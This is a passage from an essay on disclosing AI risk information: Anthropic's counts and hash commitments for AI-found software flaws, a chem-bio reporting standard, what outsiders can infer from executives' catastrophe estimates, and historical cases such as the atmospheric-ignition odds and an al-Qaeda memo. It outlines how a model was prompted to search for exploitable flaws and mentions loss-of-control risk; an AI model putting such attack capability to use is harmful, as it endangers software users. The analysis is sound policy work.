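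This news showed what was feasible, and some of it was useful to competitors. Anthropic disclosed that it had not specifically trained the model to find or exploit flaws, and that the skill had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Any rival making similar improvements could expect a similar result. Anthropic also described its search procedure, which was essentially to give the model an isolated copy of a program, ask it in a one-paragraph prompt to look for a security flaw, and repeat this many times. Outsiders lacked the model itself, which Anthropic restricted to selected partners in an effort called Project Glasswing.

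Anthropic announced the capability because defenders needed time to prepare. It expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, so silence would have kept the news from attackers only briefly. But more than 99% of the individual flaws were still unfixed, and Carlini and colleagues said it would be irresponsible to publish their details. They fully explained a few that developers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. They described others without naming the software.

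#### What Anthropic counted in public

Anthropic published totals instead of details. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. A separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had found 23,019 possible flaws. Independent security firms or Anthropic staff had carefully checked 1,752 of those that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be of high or critical severity.

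The company also started a public dashboard for the open-source flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records its first figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures, which include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
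| Reported flaws known to have been fixed | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

These totals give the public an important fact, that AI was finding flaws much faster than people could repair them, without showing attackers where to look. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up with the reports.

#### Proving possession without publishing

Carlini and colleagues admitted that their approach made some claims hard to verify, and offered cryptographic commitments as a partial remedy. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters. The same document always produces the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the document from the string or find a second document that produces it. Anthropic hashed its unpublished reports and exploits with a standard function, SHA-3, and published 15 of the hashes in April. When it later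 releases one of those documents, anyone can hash it and confirm that Anthropic had exactly that document in April.

Until then, the hash proves very little. As Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote, the hashed files could be empty. A commitment stops a company from inventing or rewriting its evidence afterwards, but readers have to take the company's word for it in the meantime.

By November, Anthropic had a ledger of 7,349 such commitments, including some for flaws it had not yet reported and some it had since withdrawn. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how each entry fills in over time:

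1. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the entry shows only the hash and the date of the commitment.
2. After Anthropic sends its report, the entry adds the flaw's status, its severity and the date of discovery.
3. When the period for private repair ends, the entry reveals the name of the software and the type of flaw. A linked page normally provides the document behind the hash, so that readers can check it.

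Anthropic does not name the software until the last stage, even though a name, like the statement "it works", does not describe a method. Attackers who knew that a particular program contained a critical flaw would not have to search thousands of others, and they could point their own AI tools at it.

The secrecy also has a time limit. For flaws reported in 2026, Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days. For reports made from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lowers the target to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest, or less if a fix comes sooner. Anthropic generally waits another 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install it. A deadline makes sense because a flaw rarely stays secret forever. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts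 Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws in the ledger that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

#### Whether the totals were believable

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) disputed that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models, and complained that Anthropic was withholding details and just saying "trust us". However, Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos Preview to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

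When Anthropic added more information to the ledger in August, outsiders could check some of its claims, and not all were well supported. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic says maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see. The security firms it hired agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 88% of the cases they reviewed. But in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

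A conclusion published without its evidence can be safe and still be wrong or exaggerated, and readers may not find out for months. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have published unpatched flaws. Software has a big advantage over bird flu here, because every flaw has a maintainer who can be told about it and can fix it, which makes the details safe to publish. The NSABB had no one who could remove the danger in this way.

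### Test results in biology and chemistry

Tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon fall between these two cases. There is no patch for a dangerous disease, but some institutions can review secret results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) used this fact in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports, the documents that companies publish about the testing of their new models. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report can earn full, half or no credit on each of the standard's 28 criteria, which mainly cover benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks).

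Many of the criteria are harmless to meet, such as stating how many questions the test had and how well human experts did on it. The risky ones have exceptions. For instance, a company should publish at least one sample question with an answer, but it may black out the dangerous parts if readers can still see how hard the task is. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented sample in which they redact the name of the organism and about a thousand words of laboratory procedure, but keep the outline of the task and a note that it was of roughly average difficulty for the test.

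If even a redacted version would reveal too much, the company can show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement about it in the report. The report then loses no credit for the omission. This arrangement resembles the secure channel that US officials promised for the bird flu papers in 2011 but never managed to set up.

McCaslin and colleagues make no similar exception for the overall judgment. They say a report should state its conclusions about the model's capabilities or level of risk, connect them to the test results, and explain what evidence would disprove them. It should also predict how well models will do in the near future and describe any notable disagreement over what the results mean. Their examples of information too dangerous to publish are all specific: how to acquire a weapon, how to complete a critical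 step of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

Publishing an overall judgment can still carry some risk. The statement "This model gives expert-level help with difficult laboratory work" reveals that such help is possible, and a thief could learn from it that the model's weights are worth stealing. If the model is already on sale, though, malicious users can find out much of this by asking it questions, while officials and the public would have no good way to assess the danger without the published judgment.

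The standard has weak points. Companies decide for themselves what is too sensitive to publish, and McCaslin and colleagues also excuse them from revealing proprietary methods, which protects commercial secrets along with dangerous ones. A high score means only that a company has reported its tests clearly, so a company could score well even if its tests were poor or its model was dangerous.

### A capability and a probability

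"A system can now do this" and "I think catastrophe is 10% likely" are both short statements that may come from people who have seen secret evidence. The first is a report that someone has accomplished a particular task. A capable listener who had thought the task impossible now knows it is worth attempting, and q for that task rises to 1.

The 10% estimate combines many possible routes to disaster, including engineered diseases, cyberattacks and loss of control over systems that nobody has built yet, without showing how much each contributes. Someone considering a particular attack would learn almost nothing from the estimate about whether that attack is possible, how likely they would be to succeed, or what it would cost.

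The two statements also have different kinds of support. Anthropic can eventually release the report behind a hash and show that its model found a flaw. An executive could publish the hash of a dated note containing an estimate, with random text added so that nobody could identify the number by trying every percentage. Releasing the note later would prove what the executive had believed, but not that the belief was correct.

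One statement is a fact and the other a probability, but that isn't the whole difference, because a probability can also prompt people to act if it concerns something specific they could do. Suppose a laboratory director says a particular experiment has a 90% chance of working. In the invented example above, that would raise q from 20% to 90% and the group's expected gain from 10 to 45, which is more than enough to make it try.

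## What an overall estimate tells someone who means harm

An overall estimate such as Amodei's 25% contains no information about targets, methods or materials. Someone planning to spread a disease still needs the organism, the laboratory skill and a way to release it, and someone planning to attack a hospital's computers still needs a flaw in the software. The estimate doesn't help them get any of these, so it fails the first of the four tests, usability for harm.

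The estimate does little better on the second test, whether the information is new to those who would misuse it. Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Hubinger have all given figures in public, mostly between 10% and 25%. If another chief executive announced an estimate of 15%, people would learn something about that executive but very little about AI, because well-informed people have been quoting similar odds for years.

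A rival company or a foreign government has more uses for an overall estimate than a criminal does. A rival might quote it to regulators or customers, though losing customers would hurt the company without endangering the public. A government negotiating over limits on AI might take a high estimate from the other side as a sign that it badly wants a deal. That could weaken the other side's bargaining position, but its frankness might also make a deal easier to reach.

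A better argument for withholding the number is that a chief executive may have based it partly on test results the public hasn't seen, and a careful listener may be able to infer those results from it. This is indirect disclosure, meaning what listeners can infer about undisclosed facts from a statement, a change in it, or a refusal to make it.

### How much a listener can work out from a probability

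Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, studied how far this kind of reasoning can go under ideal conditions. Suppose two people start with the same probabilities and then see different evidence. Aumann proved that if each knows the other's current probability for some event, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes how two such people could reach agreement. They take turns announcing their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. After a finite number of rounds they agree, although neither has described any evidence. Except in rare cases, they also arrive at the probability they would have reached by sharing all their evidence.

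In the model, a listener can sometimes learn as much from a bare number as from the evidence behind it, which seems to favour secrecy. This is possible because different evidence almost always leads to slightly different probabilities. A listener who knows everything the speaker might have seen, and exactly what probability each possibility would produce, can work back from the number to the evidence. People outside an AI company can't do this with its leaders' estimates, because they have no such list and the leaders give round figures.

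The method fails when different evidence leads to the same number. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the coins match. Each thinks the chance is 50% whatever their own coin shows, so they learn nothing by exchanging probabilities, though showing each other the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) argued in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite conversation, "no matter how crazy it sounds", could take place between rational people in some context. If a leader published estimates of 10%, 25% and 15% in successive years, those estimates would fit many different histories of secret findings, including one with no secret findings.

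Even under ideal conditions, an overall estimate only lets the listener pick out one possibility from a list they already have. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, so it can distinguish at most 101 possibilities, about as many as one keystroke can. The laboratory procedure that McCaslin and colleagues redacted in their invented example was about a thousand words long. A single estimate could still help an attacker who had narrowed the choice to four methods and wanted to know which of them worked, but only if the attacker knew how each answer would affect the executive's estimate of a global catastrophe.

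### When a leader's estimate jumps

Outsiders have a better chance of learning whether a company has found something at all. Suppose, using invented figures, that they think there is a 5% chance that a company has recently made a dangerous discovery and kept it secret. The chief executive then raises their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%. Outsiders think a jump like that is 60% likely if there is a discovery and 10% likely if there isn't, since people also change their minds for other reasons.

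Imagine 1,000 companies in this position. Fifty have made a discovery, and 30 of their leaders raise their estimates. The other 950 have found nothing, but 95 of their leaders raise their estimates too. Of the 125 jumps, 30 come from companies with a discovery, so outsiders who see a jump should now put the chance of one at 24%:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

Now suppose the leader says that the whole increase comes from biology. A leader who had no new biological finding would rarely say that, so the 10% falls to 2%. If outsiders first put the chance of a secret biological discovery at 5%, they would now put it at 61%. The leader still hasn't described any organism or technique, but has ruled out most of the innocent explanations.

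A refusal to answer can be almost as informative as a jump in the estimate. If a leader who has always given a figure suddenly declines, and outsiders think a refusal is 50% likely after a discovery and 10% likely without one, their probability that there has been a discovery rises from 5% to 21%. Bostrom made a similar point about secrecy in general, that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

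| What outsiders observe | How likely with a discovery | How likely without one | Chance of a discovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate jumps | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| The estimate doesn't jump | 40% | 90% | 2% |
| The estimate jumps, and the leader blames biology | 60% | 2% | 61% (biological) |
| A leader who always answered declines | 50% | 10% | 21% |
| A leader who never answers declines | 100% | 100% | 5% |

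Each row starts from a 5% chance of a discovery. How far outsiders move from there depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 6 for the jump, 30 for the jump blamed on biology and 5 for the sudden silence. Repeating the previous answer is also evidence, and lowers the chance to about 2%. A leader who usually answers therefore can't avoid giving outsiders some evidence. Declining just this once would hide very little, since outsiders would put the chance of a discovery at 21% instead of the 24% they would reach after the jump, and it would leave the public without the estimate.

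### What the inference is worth to an attacker

After the jump, outsiders have more reason to believe that a discovery exists, but they don't know how to repeat it or, unless the leader has named a cause, what field it is in. That is of little use to a criminal, but it might be useful to a spy. Suppose stealing the discovery would be worth 100 to a spy, and an attempt would cost 15 and certainly succeed if there were anything to steal. If the chance of a discovery rises from 5% to 24%, the expected gain rises from 5 to 24, which makes the attempt worthwhile.

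Foreign intelligence services probably already consider leading AI companies worth spying on, if only for their model weights. Outsiders may also start out much more than 5% sure that a company has a dangerous secret. Anyone who reads Anthropic's dashboard, for example, knows that the company holds details of thousands of unfixed software flaws. If someone is already 95% sure, a jump in the overall estimate raises that only to 99%.

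The 10% chance of a jump without a discovery is probably too low as well. A change of wording doubled the typical answer in the AI Impacts survey, so rewording a question might be enough to produce a jump. Leaders may also become more worried because a law has failed or a competitor has been careless. If the chance of a jump without a discovery is 30%, seeing a jump should raise outsiders' estimate that there was a discovery from 5% to only about 10%.

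Rivals are just as unsure why an estimate has risen, and the uncertainty matters more to them. A higher estimate might mean that the company's models have become more capable than expected, which could encourage a rival to hurry, as in Ding's model. It might also mean that a safety method has failed, which ought to make the rival more careful. In either case, the rival wouldn't learn how to build anything from the estimate.

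The biological case is more serious. An estimate of 61% gives a hostile laboratory some reason to think that AI has become useful for its work, and it could start questioning whatever models it can get. This is an idea hazard like the one the bird flu results created, but much vaguer. The danger comes mainly from the explanation attached to the number, so a leader worried about it could leave out the explanation and still publish the overall figure.

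### Making an estimate less revealing

A leader could publish an estimate on the same date every year. The timing would then reveal nothing, and a change could have many innocent explanations, such as the year's elections, research papers and new products. The company would also have had some time to deal with whatever it had found. But an unscheduled estimate after bad news would attract the suspicion the schedule was meant to prevent, while a leader who refused to make exceptions might leave the public with a figure eleven months out of date.

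Regular publication can also affect what people are willing to say. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. The study found evidence that publishing detailed transcripts of the committee's meetings had stifled dissent and seemed to make the debate worse. A company could reduce this problem by publishing the leader's estimate but keeping the discussion behind it private.

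A leader could also publish a range, such as "between 10% and 30%", so that outsiders wouldn't see a move from 15% to 20%. Suppose the published range changes in 15% of cases with a discovery and 5% of cases without one. Outsiders who see it change would then raise their probability of a discovery from 5% to 14%, instead of to 24%. But the public would lose the same detail, and a very wide range would be as uninformative as the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. A small move across a boundary, say from 29% to 31%, would also look more important than it was.

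#### Consistent refusal

The last row of the table describes a method that government agencies already use. In the 1970s a journalist asked the CIA for information about the Hughes Glomar Explorer, a ship built to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. According to OGIS (2024), the US office that handles disputes over freedom-of-information requests, even confirming that records existed would have officially acknowledged a classified project. So the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" their existence, and lawyers still call such a reply a Glomar response.

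The FBI gives the same kind of answer when someone asks for records about another person. *Greenspan vs USA* (2025), a court opinion, quotes a letter in which the FBI called this its "standard response" and added that it "should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist". This reassurance is believable only if the FBI gives that response whether or not it has records. If it refused only when it had them, every refusal would confirm that they existed.

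The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* considers a consistent refusal adequate in most situations, but not in some exceptionally sensitive ones, where special exclusions in the law let agencies treat records as outside the Act. A chief executive has no honest equivalent, because repeating last year's estimate of 10% after privately moving to 20% would be a false statement.

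Refusal also has to begin before there is anything to hide. Amodei has already given a number, so it is too late for him, although a new chief executive could adopt the policy on the first day. A leader who never answers protects the company's secrets by telling the public nothing. The public loses a lot this way, only to prevent an inference that, in the basic example, would leave outsiders thinking there was probably no discovery.

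William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, argued in *Principles for the AGI Race* that "information leaking to enemies" shouldn't be a trump card in every circumstance, and that those who invoke it need a specific account of the threat, based on active intelligence. He also suggested asking outsiders about hypothetical situations before any of them is possible. A company could then learn what risks legislators would accept without revealing whether it had run into those risks. But the company's leader should be careful about answering such questions too precisely. If a chief executive says "I would go to 40% if a model could do this" and later announces 40%, everyone can guess that a model can now do it.

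### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

The best-known historical example of a bare probability of catastrophe is the "three in a million" chance that an atomic bomb would set fire to the Earth's atmosphere. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more energy, which might cause more fusion, until the reaction spread around the world.

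J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became scientific head of the bomb project, took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, the director of the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided they needed more experiments to be sure the reaction wouldn't happen. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, did some calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

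#### Where the number came from

In 1959, the writer Pearl S. Buck published the figure of three in a million in the magazine *The American Weekly*, in her account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", but calculation "proved the figures slightly less". So three in a million was the highest chance he would accept, and the supposed estimate was slightly lower. Even careful writers get this wrong. Horgan, for example, gives the odds as one in three million.

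Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability. After a professor of radiation physics repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

In 2000 the physicist Adrian Kent looked into the matter again and asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. This time Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large", which doesn't fit very well with the idea that Buck had misunderstood Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also examined the Los Alamos physicists' 1946 report on ignition and found no basis in it for deriving a probability. But as far as Kent knew, Compton had never corrected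 Buck's article, so he inferred that Compton probably had given the figure.

Bethe himself sounded less certain at first. He told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely", Time reported. But in 1982, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute". There was some reason for doubt. Wiescher and Langanke point out that before the first test, in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

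The 1946 report deliberately used assumptions that exaggerated the danger. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 essay that works through the report's physics, explains that even then the air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion supplied it. The report still ended by calling for more work. The physicists therefore seem to have had very good reasons to rule out ignition and a little doubt about those reasons, but no calculated probability.

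The story has survived Bethe's denials. The 2026 essay responded to an OpenAI researcher who, commenting on a petition about slowing AI, had cited the first test as a case of people going ahead although they thought they might ignite the atmosphere. Compton's number came with no reasoning that readers could check, and physicists have been trying to correct it ever since.

#### What publication would have given away

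Suppose Compton really had such an estimate and had published it early in 1945. The project was still secret. According to *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), the secrecy was mainly meant to stop Germany from finding out that the United States and Britain were hurrying to build nuclear weapons. If a senior American physicist had announced the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, the Germans would have had a strong reason to think his country was building one.

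The figure itself would hardly have mattered, because "There is no chance that our bomb will ignite the atmosphere" would have been just as damaging. The Germans were also already familiar with the fear of a runaway reaction. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that Heisenberg couldn't say for certain whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the Earth turning into a glowing star. Inside Science adds that Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942. The valuable information for the Germans would have been that the Americans were still pursuing one.

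Once the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the project, there was much less reason to hide the conclusion that a bomb would not ignite the air or water around it. Bethe (1946) published that conclusion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March and gave his reasons. He explained that the air or water around a bomb would reach about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the fastest of the important reactions takes millions of years to use up its fuel.

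The public could learn the conclusion and much of the reasoning long before it could learn the details. The US government kept the more technical Los Alamos report, which also considered much larger bombs, classified for decades, until 1979 (according to Wiescher and Langanke) or 1973 (according to Nautilus). When physicists at Oak Ridge measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse in the early 1950s, security rules prevented anyone from telling them directly why the results mattered.

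Wartime secrecy still had a drawback. At three in a million, with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the expected number of deaths would have been about 7,000, spread across countries where people did not know anyone was taking the risk. Saunders notes that the project did not tell most of Congress either, and argues that if there was serious doubt about whether Congress would approve, someone should have told it. A confidential briefing would have given some elected representatives a say without alerting Germany.

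#### An open project with the same kind of risk

Physicists have also published probabilities of global catastrophe for a machine that was never secret. Around 2000, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to run a new particle collider, some people worried that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated a chance below 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life. Another group gave several upper limits, the weakest of which was 1 in 100,000 in the revised version of its paper.

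Nobody could use these numbers to do harm or infer a secret from them, because the physicists had based them on the survival of the Moon and the rate at which stars explode. Publication also exposed a mistake. The second group had originally said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but it withdrew the reassurance after Kent objected. He calculated that even the group's revised limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow an expected 60,000 deaths.

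Everyone knows that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build more powerful AI, so an estimate from one of their leaders can't reveal that the project exists, as Compton's would have done. In this respect the companies resemble Brookhaven. But their leaders may be relying on secret evidence, as wartime Los Alamos did and the Brookhaven physicists did not. The 1945 comparison would apply much more closely if a chief executive announced a 10% chance of losing control of a particular system that the company had never mentioned. Rivals would then learn that the system existed, whether the figure was 10% or 1%.

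## Warnings that draw attention to a danger

A warning can do harm without revealing a method or a secret, because talking about a danger may lead hostile people to look into something they could have found in any library. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. A real case supports this argument, and it is the most serious one for treating general judgments of AI risk as hazardous because it applies even when a judgment contains nothing new.

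### The 1999 al-Qaeda memo

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, who had died in an American air strike that November. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the Journal paid a looter $1,100 for the desktop, and US officials confirmed that its files were authentic.

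One file was a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, who had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. Despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Zawahiri wrote, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly worrying about how simple they were to make from materials anyone could get. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message from Cullison's later article in The Atlantic.

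He didn't say which enemy he meant. One candidate is William Cohen, then the US defence secretary, who went on television in November 1997 with a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. Peter Klein, a producer at the television programme 60 Minutes, told WNYC Studios' *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) that the enemy in the memo was himself "and all the other reporters who cover bio-terrorism".

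The memo is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, but it is one man's explanation of his own interest, and there are other explanations. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, traced al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. In 1998, a year before the memo, bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. American warnings may therefore have directed a group that already wanted such weapons towards a particular kind.

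### What the programme achieved

Al-Zawahiri and Atif started their programme in May 1999, under the code name "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. In *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004), a History News Network blogger was unimpressed by this sum and by the reading list, which included books from 1921, 1949 and 1964, and concluded that there were more important things to worry about.

The early results support the blogger. The first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, never obtained a strain of anthrax that causes disease, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, a former Malaysian army officer with a bachelor's degree, worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it.

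The WMD Commission, a presidential commission that reviewed US intelligence, took the programme more seriously. Its *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan* describes the programme as extensive, well organised and more advanced than analysts had thought before the war. Some reports indicated that al-Qaeda had acquired several biological agents and could make a limited amount of one of them. The commission had doubts about their reliability, and it agreed with the pre-war judgment that al-Qaeda had no large-scale biological capability. The programme killed nobody, while the hijackers of September 2001 used box cutters and airliners to kill nearly 3,000 people.

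The warnings had also made the weapons sound easier to make than they were. As the Combating Terrorism Center points out, large teams of experts in the American and Soviet programmes ran into serious problems. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, but when it tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain. A false claim that germ weapons are easy to make can start a weapons programme, even if it isn't strictly an information hazard. The exaggeration may have wasted al-Qaeda's time, but a group that underestimates the difficulty at first may learn, and al-Qaeda had only two years.

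The warnings did serve some purpose. A month after his television appearance, Cohen announced a plan to vaccinate all American troops against anthrax. A secret briefing could have prepared the army for the vaccinations, but they would have been harder to explain to the soldiers.

### How an AI estimate compares

Cohen and many of the reporters named a weapon, so an attacker didn't have to choose among many. Amodei's 25% estimate covers every kind of disaster, so a terrorist who took it seriously would still have to search through all of them.

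The warnings also described germ weapons as cheap, which mattered to an organisation prepared to spend about the price of a used car. In the earlier formula, the warnings lowered C, the group's expected cost, as well as raising V, the value of success. A group can't learn the cost of an attack from a percentage estimate of AI risk. The superintelligence that Hubinger fears most would need data centres and engineers that no terrorist group can afford.

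Finally, al-Zawahiri said the warnings reached people who hadn't thought of the idea, but it is hard to imagine a malicious person in 2026 who hasn't heard that AI could be dangerous.

In January 2026, Amodei warned that models might soon help some people with no training in biology to make a bioweapon. This warning is much closer to Cohen's, because it names a weapon and suggests that the skill needed to make it is falling. Anyone who accepts the lesson of the memo should worry about this warning before the 25%. But there are good reasons to publish it too, since legislators can't guard against a danger unless someone describes it to them.

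### Whether warnings speed up the race

The memo is about terrorists, but people in AI more often worry about investors, companies and governments. A technology that could kill everyone must be extremely powerful, and some of them will pay attention only to its power. If they rush to build it, the warning has helped to cause what it warned of. Bostrom himself wrote, more generally, that studying existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, might do more harm than good, though "one likes to believe" that on balance it helps.

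The best-known evidence is a tweet by Sam Altman about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) According to Altman, Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot, which reprinted the tweet, read it as a retort, because Yudkowsky had more or less accused Altman two months earlier of helping to doom the human race.

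Altman was in a position to know why he helped found OpenAI, so the remark deserves some weight. But it doesn't distinguish the effect of Yudkowsky's warnings from the effect of his enthusiasm. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, and only later began warning about it. Some of the people he interested in AGI may have been drawn by his earlier enthusiasm.

The founders of the leading AI companies acted partly out of fear, and each new company added to the competition. In a 2015 email that later came out in litigation, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the front. In early 2023, the blogger thezvi complained in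 *AI #2* that Musk, who had founded OpenAI to compete with Google, had "freaked out about AI again" and was planning a company to compete with OpenAI.

This supports the argument, but these people were moved by a detailed case that superintelligence was possible and that whoever built it would matter enormously. They didn't need a percentage estimate of the risk. They also had ordinary motives. Musk thought ChatGPT was "too woke", according to thezvi. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a small model that people could run at home, partly because this would make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The programmer Simon Willison published the email after it emerged in a court case in 2026. Companies also compete in this way over products that nobody thinks are dangerous.

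Nobody can say how AI would have developed without the warnings. It might have arrived a few years later, or at about the same time from companies with less interest in safety.

#### Warnings that led people to call for restraint

Warnings have also created pressure for caution. About a week after the *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, the British government announced an international summit on AI safety. At the summit that November, the United States, China and others signed a declaration acknowledging the potential for catastrophic harm. The statement was only one of the causes, but it made the subject respectable for politicians.

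The response in September 2026 was faster. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's resignation. Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* (2026) adds that about 1,400 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to build tools for slowing automated AI development. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's share sale halted until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, which does not fit well with the idea that warnings are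 meant to attract investors.

These were only proposals, however, and Solender found no sign that the House's Republican leaders considered the matter pressing. The House had only four working days left before the election. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called the whole thing a "doom loop".

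On the Tuesday that Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the standard case for racing. "We can't pause," he said, because China wouldn't, and if China pulled ahead in AI "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). His reason was China's progress, which he could see without knowing anyone's p(doom).

#### Why the same warning can have opposite effects

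A government might draw either conclusion from a warning, depending on which part of the warning it believes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would spend 30 on a crash programme to build advanced AI. It would lose 100 if it stayed out and AI turned out to determine which country dominates the world, and it would lose 200 in a catastrophe.

| What the government believes | Expected loss if it stays out | Expected loss if it races | Better choice |
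|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a 20% chance of being decisive | 20 | 30 | Stay out |
| AI has a 50% chance of being decisive | 50 | 30 | Race |
| The same 50%, and racing adds 25 points to the chance of catastrophe | 50 | 80 | Stay out |
| The same 50%, but racing adds only 5 points because others will race anyway | 50 | 40 | Race |

A government that hears only about AI's power starts to race. It stops if it also comes to believe that its own programme would greatly increase the danger. Bessent's view is that rivals will press on regardless, so restraint adds little safety. An agreement that also bound China would change that, so people who want one have a reason to talk about the danger openly.

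A bare estimate of 25% is consistent with almost any position in the table. It implies that AI is powerful but doesn't show how much of the risk a particular government would add by joining in. If that is the worry, a leader could remedy it by saying more, for example that most of the 25% comes from racing.

#### Whether leaders give this reason

It is unclear whether any company leader has ever withheld an estimate for fear of attracting attention or speeding up a race. Amodei has objected to the term p(doom) and to the idea of a fixed probability, but neither objection concerns who might hear an estimate. The argument may be sound even if no company leader has used it, but it can't be assumed to explain their silence.

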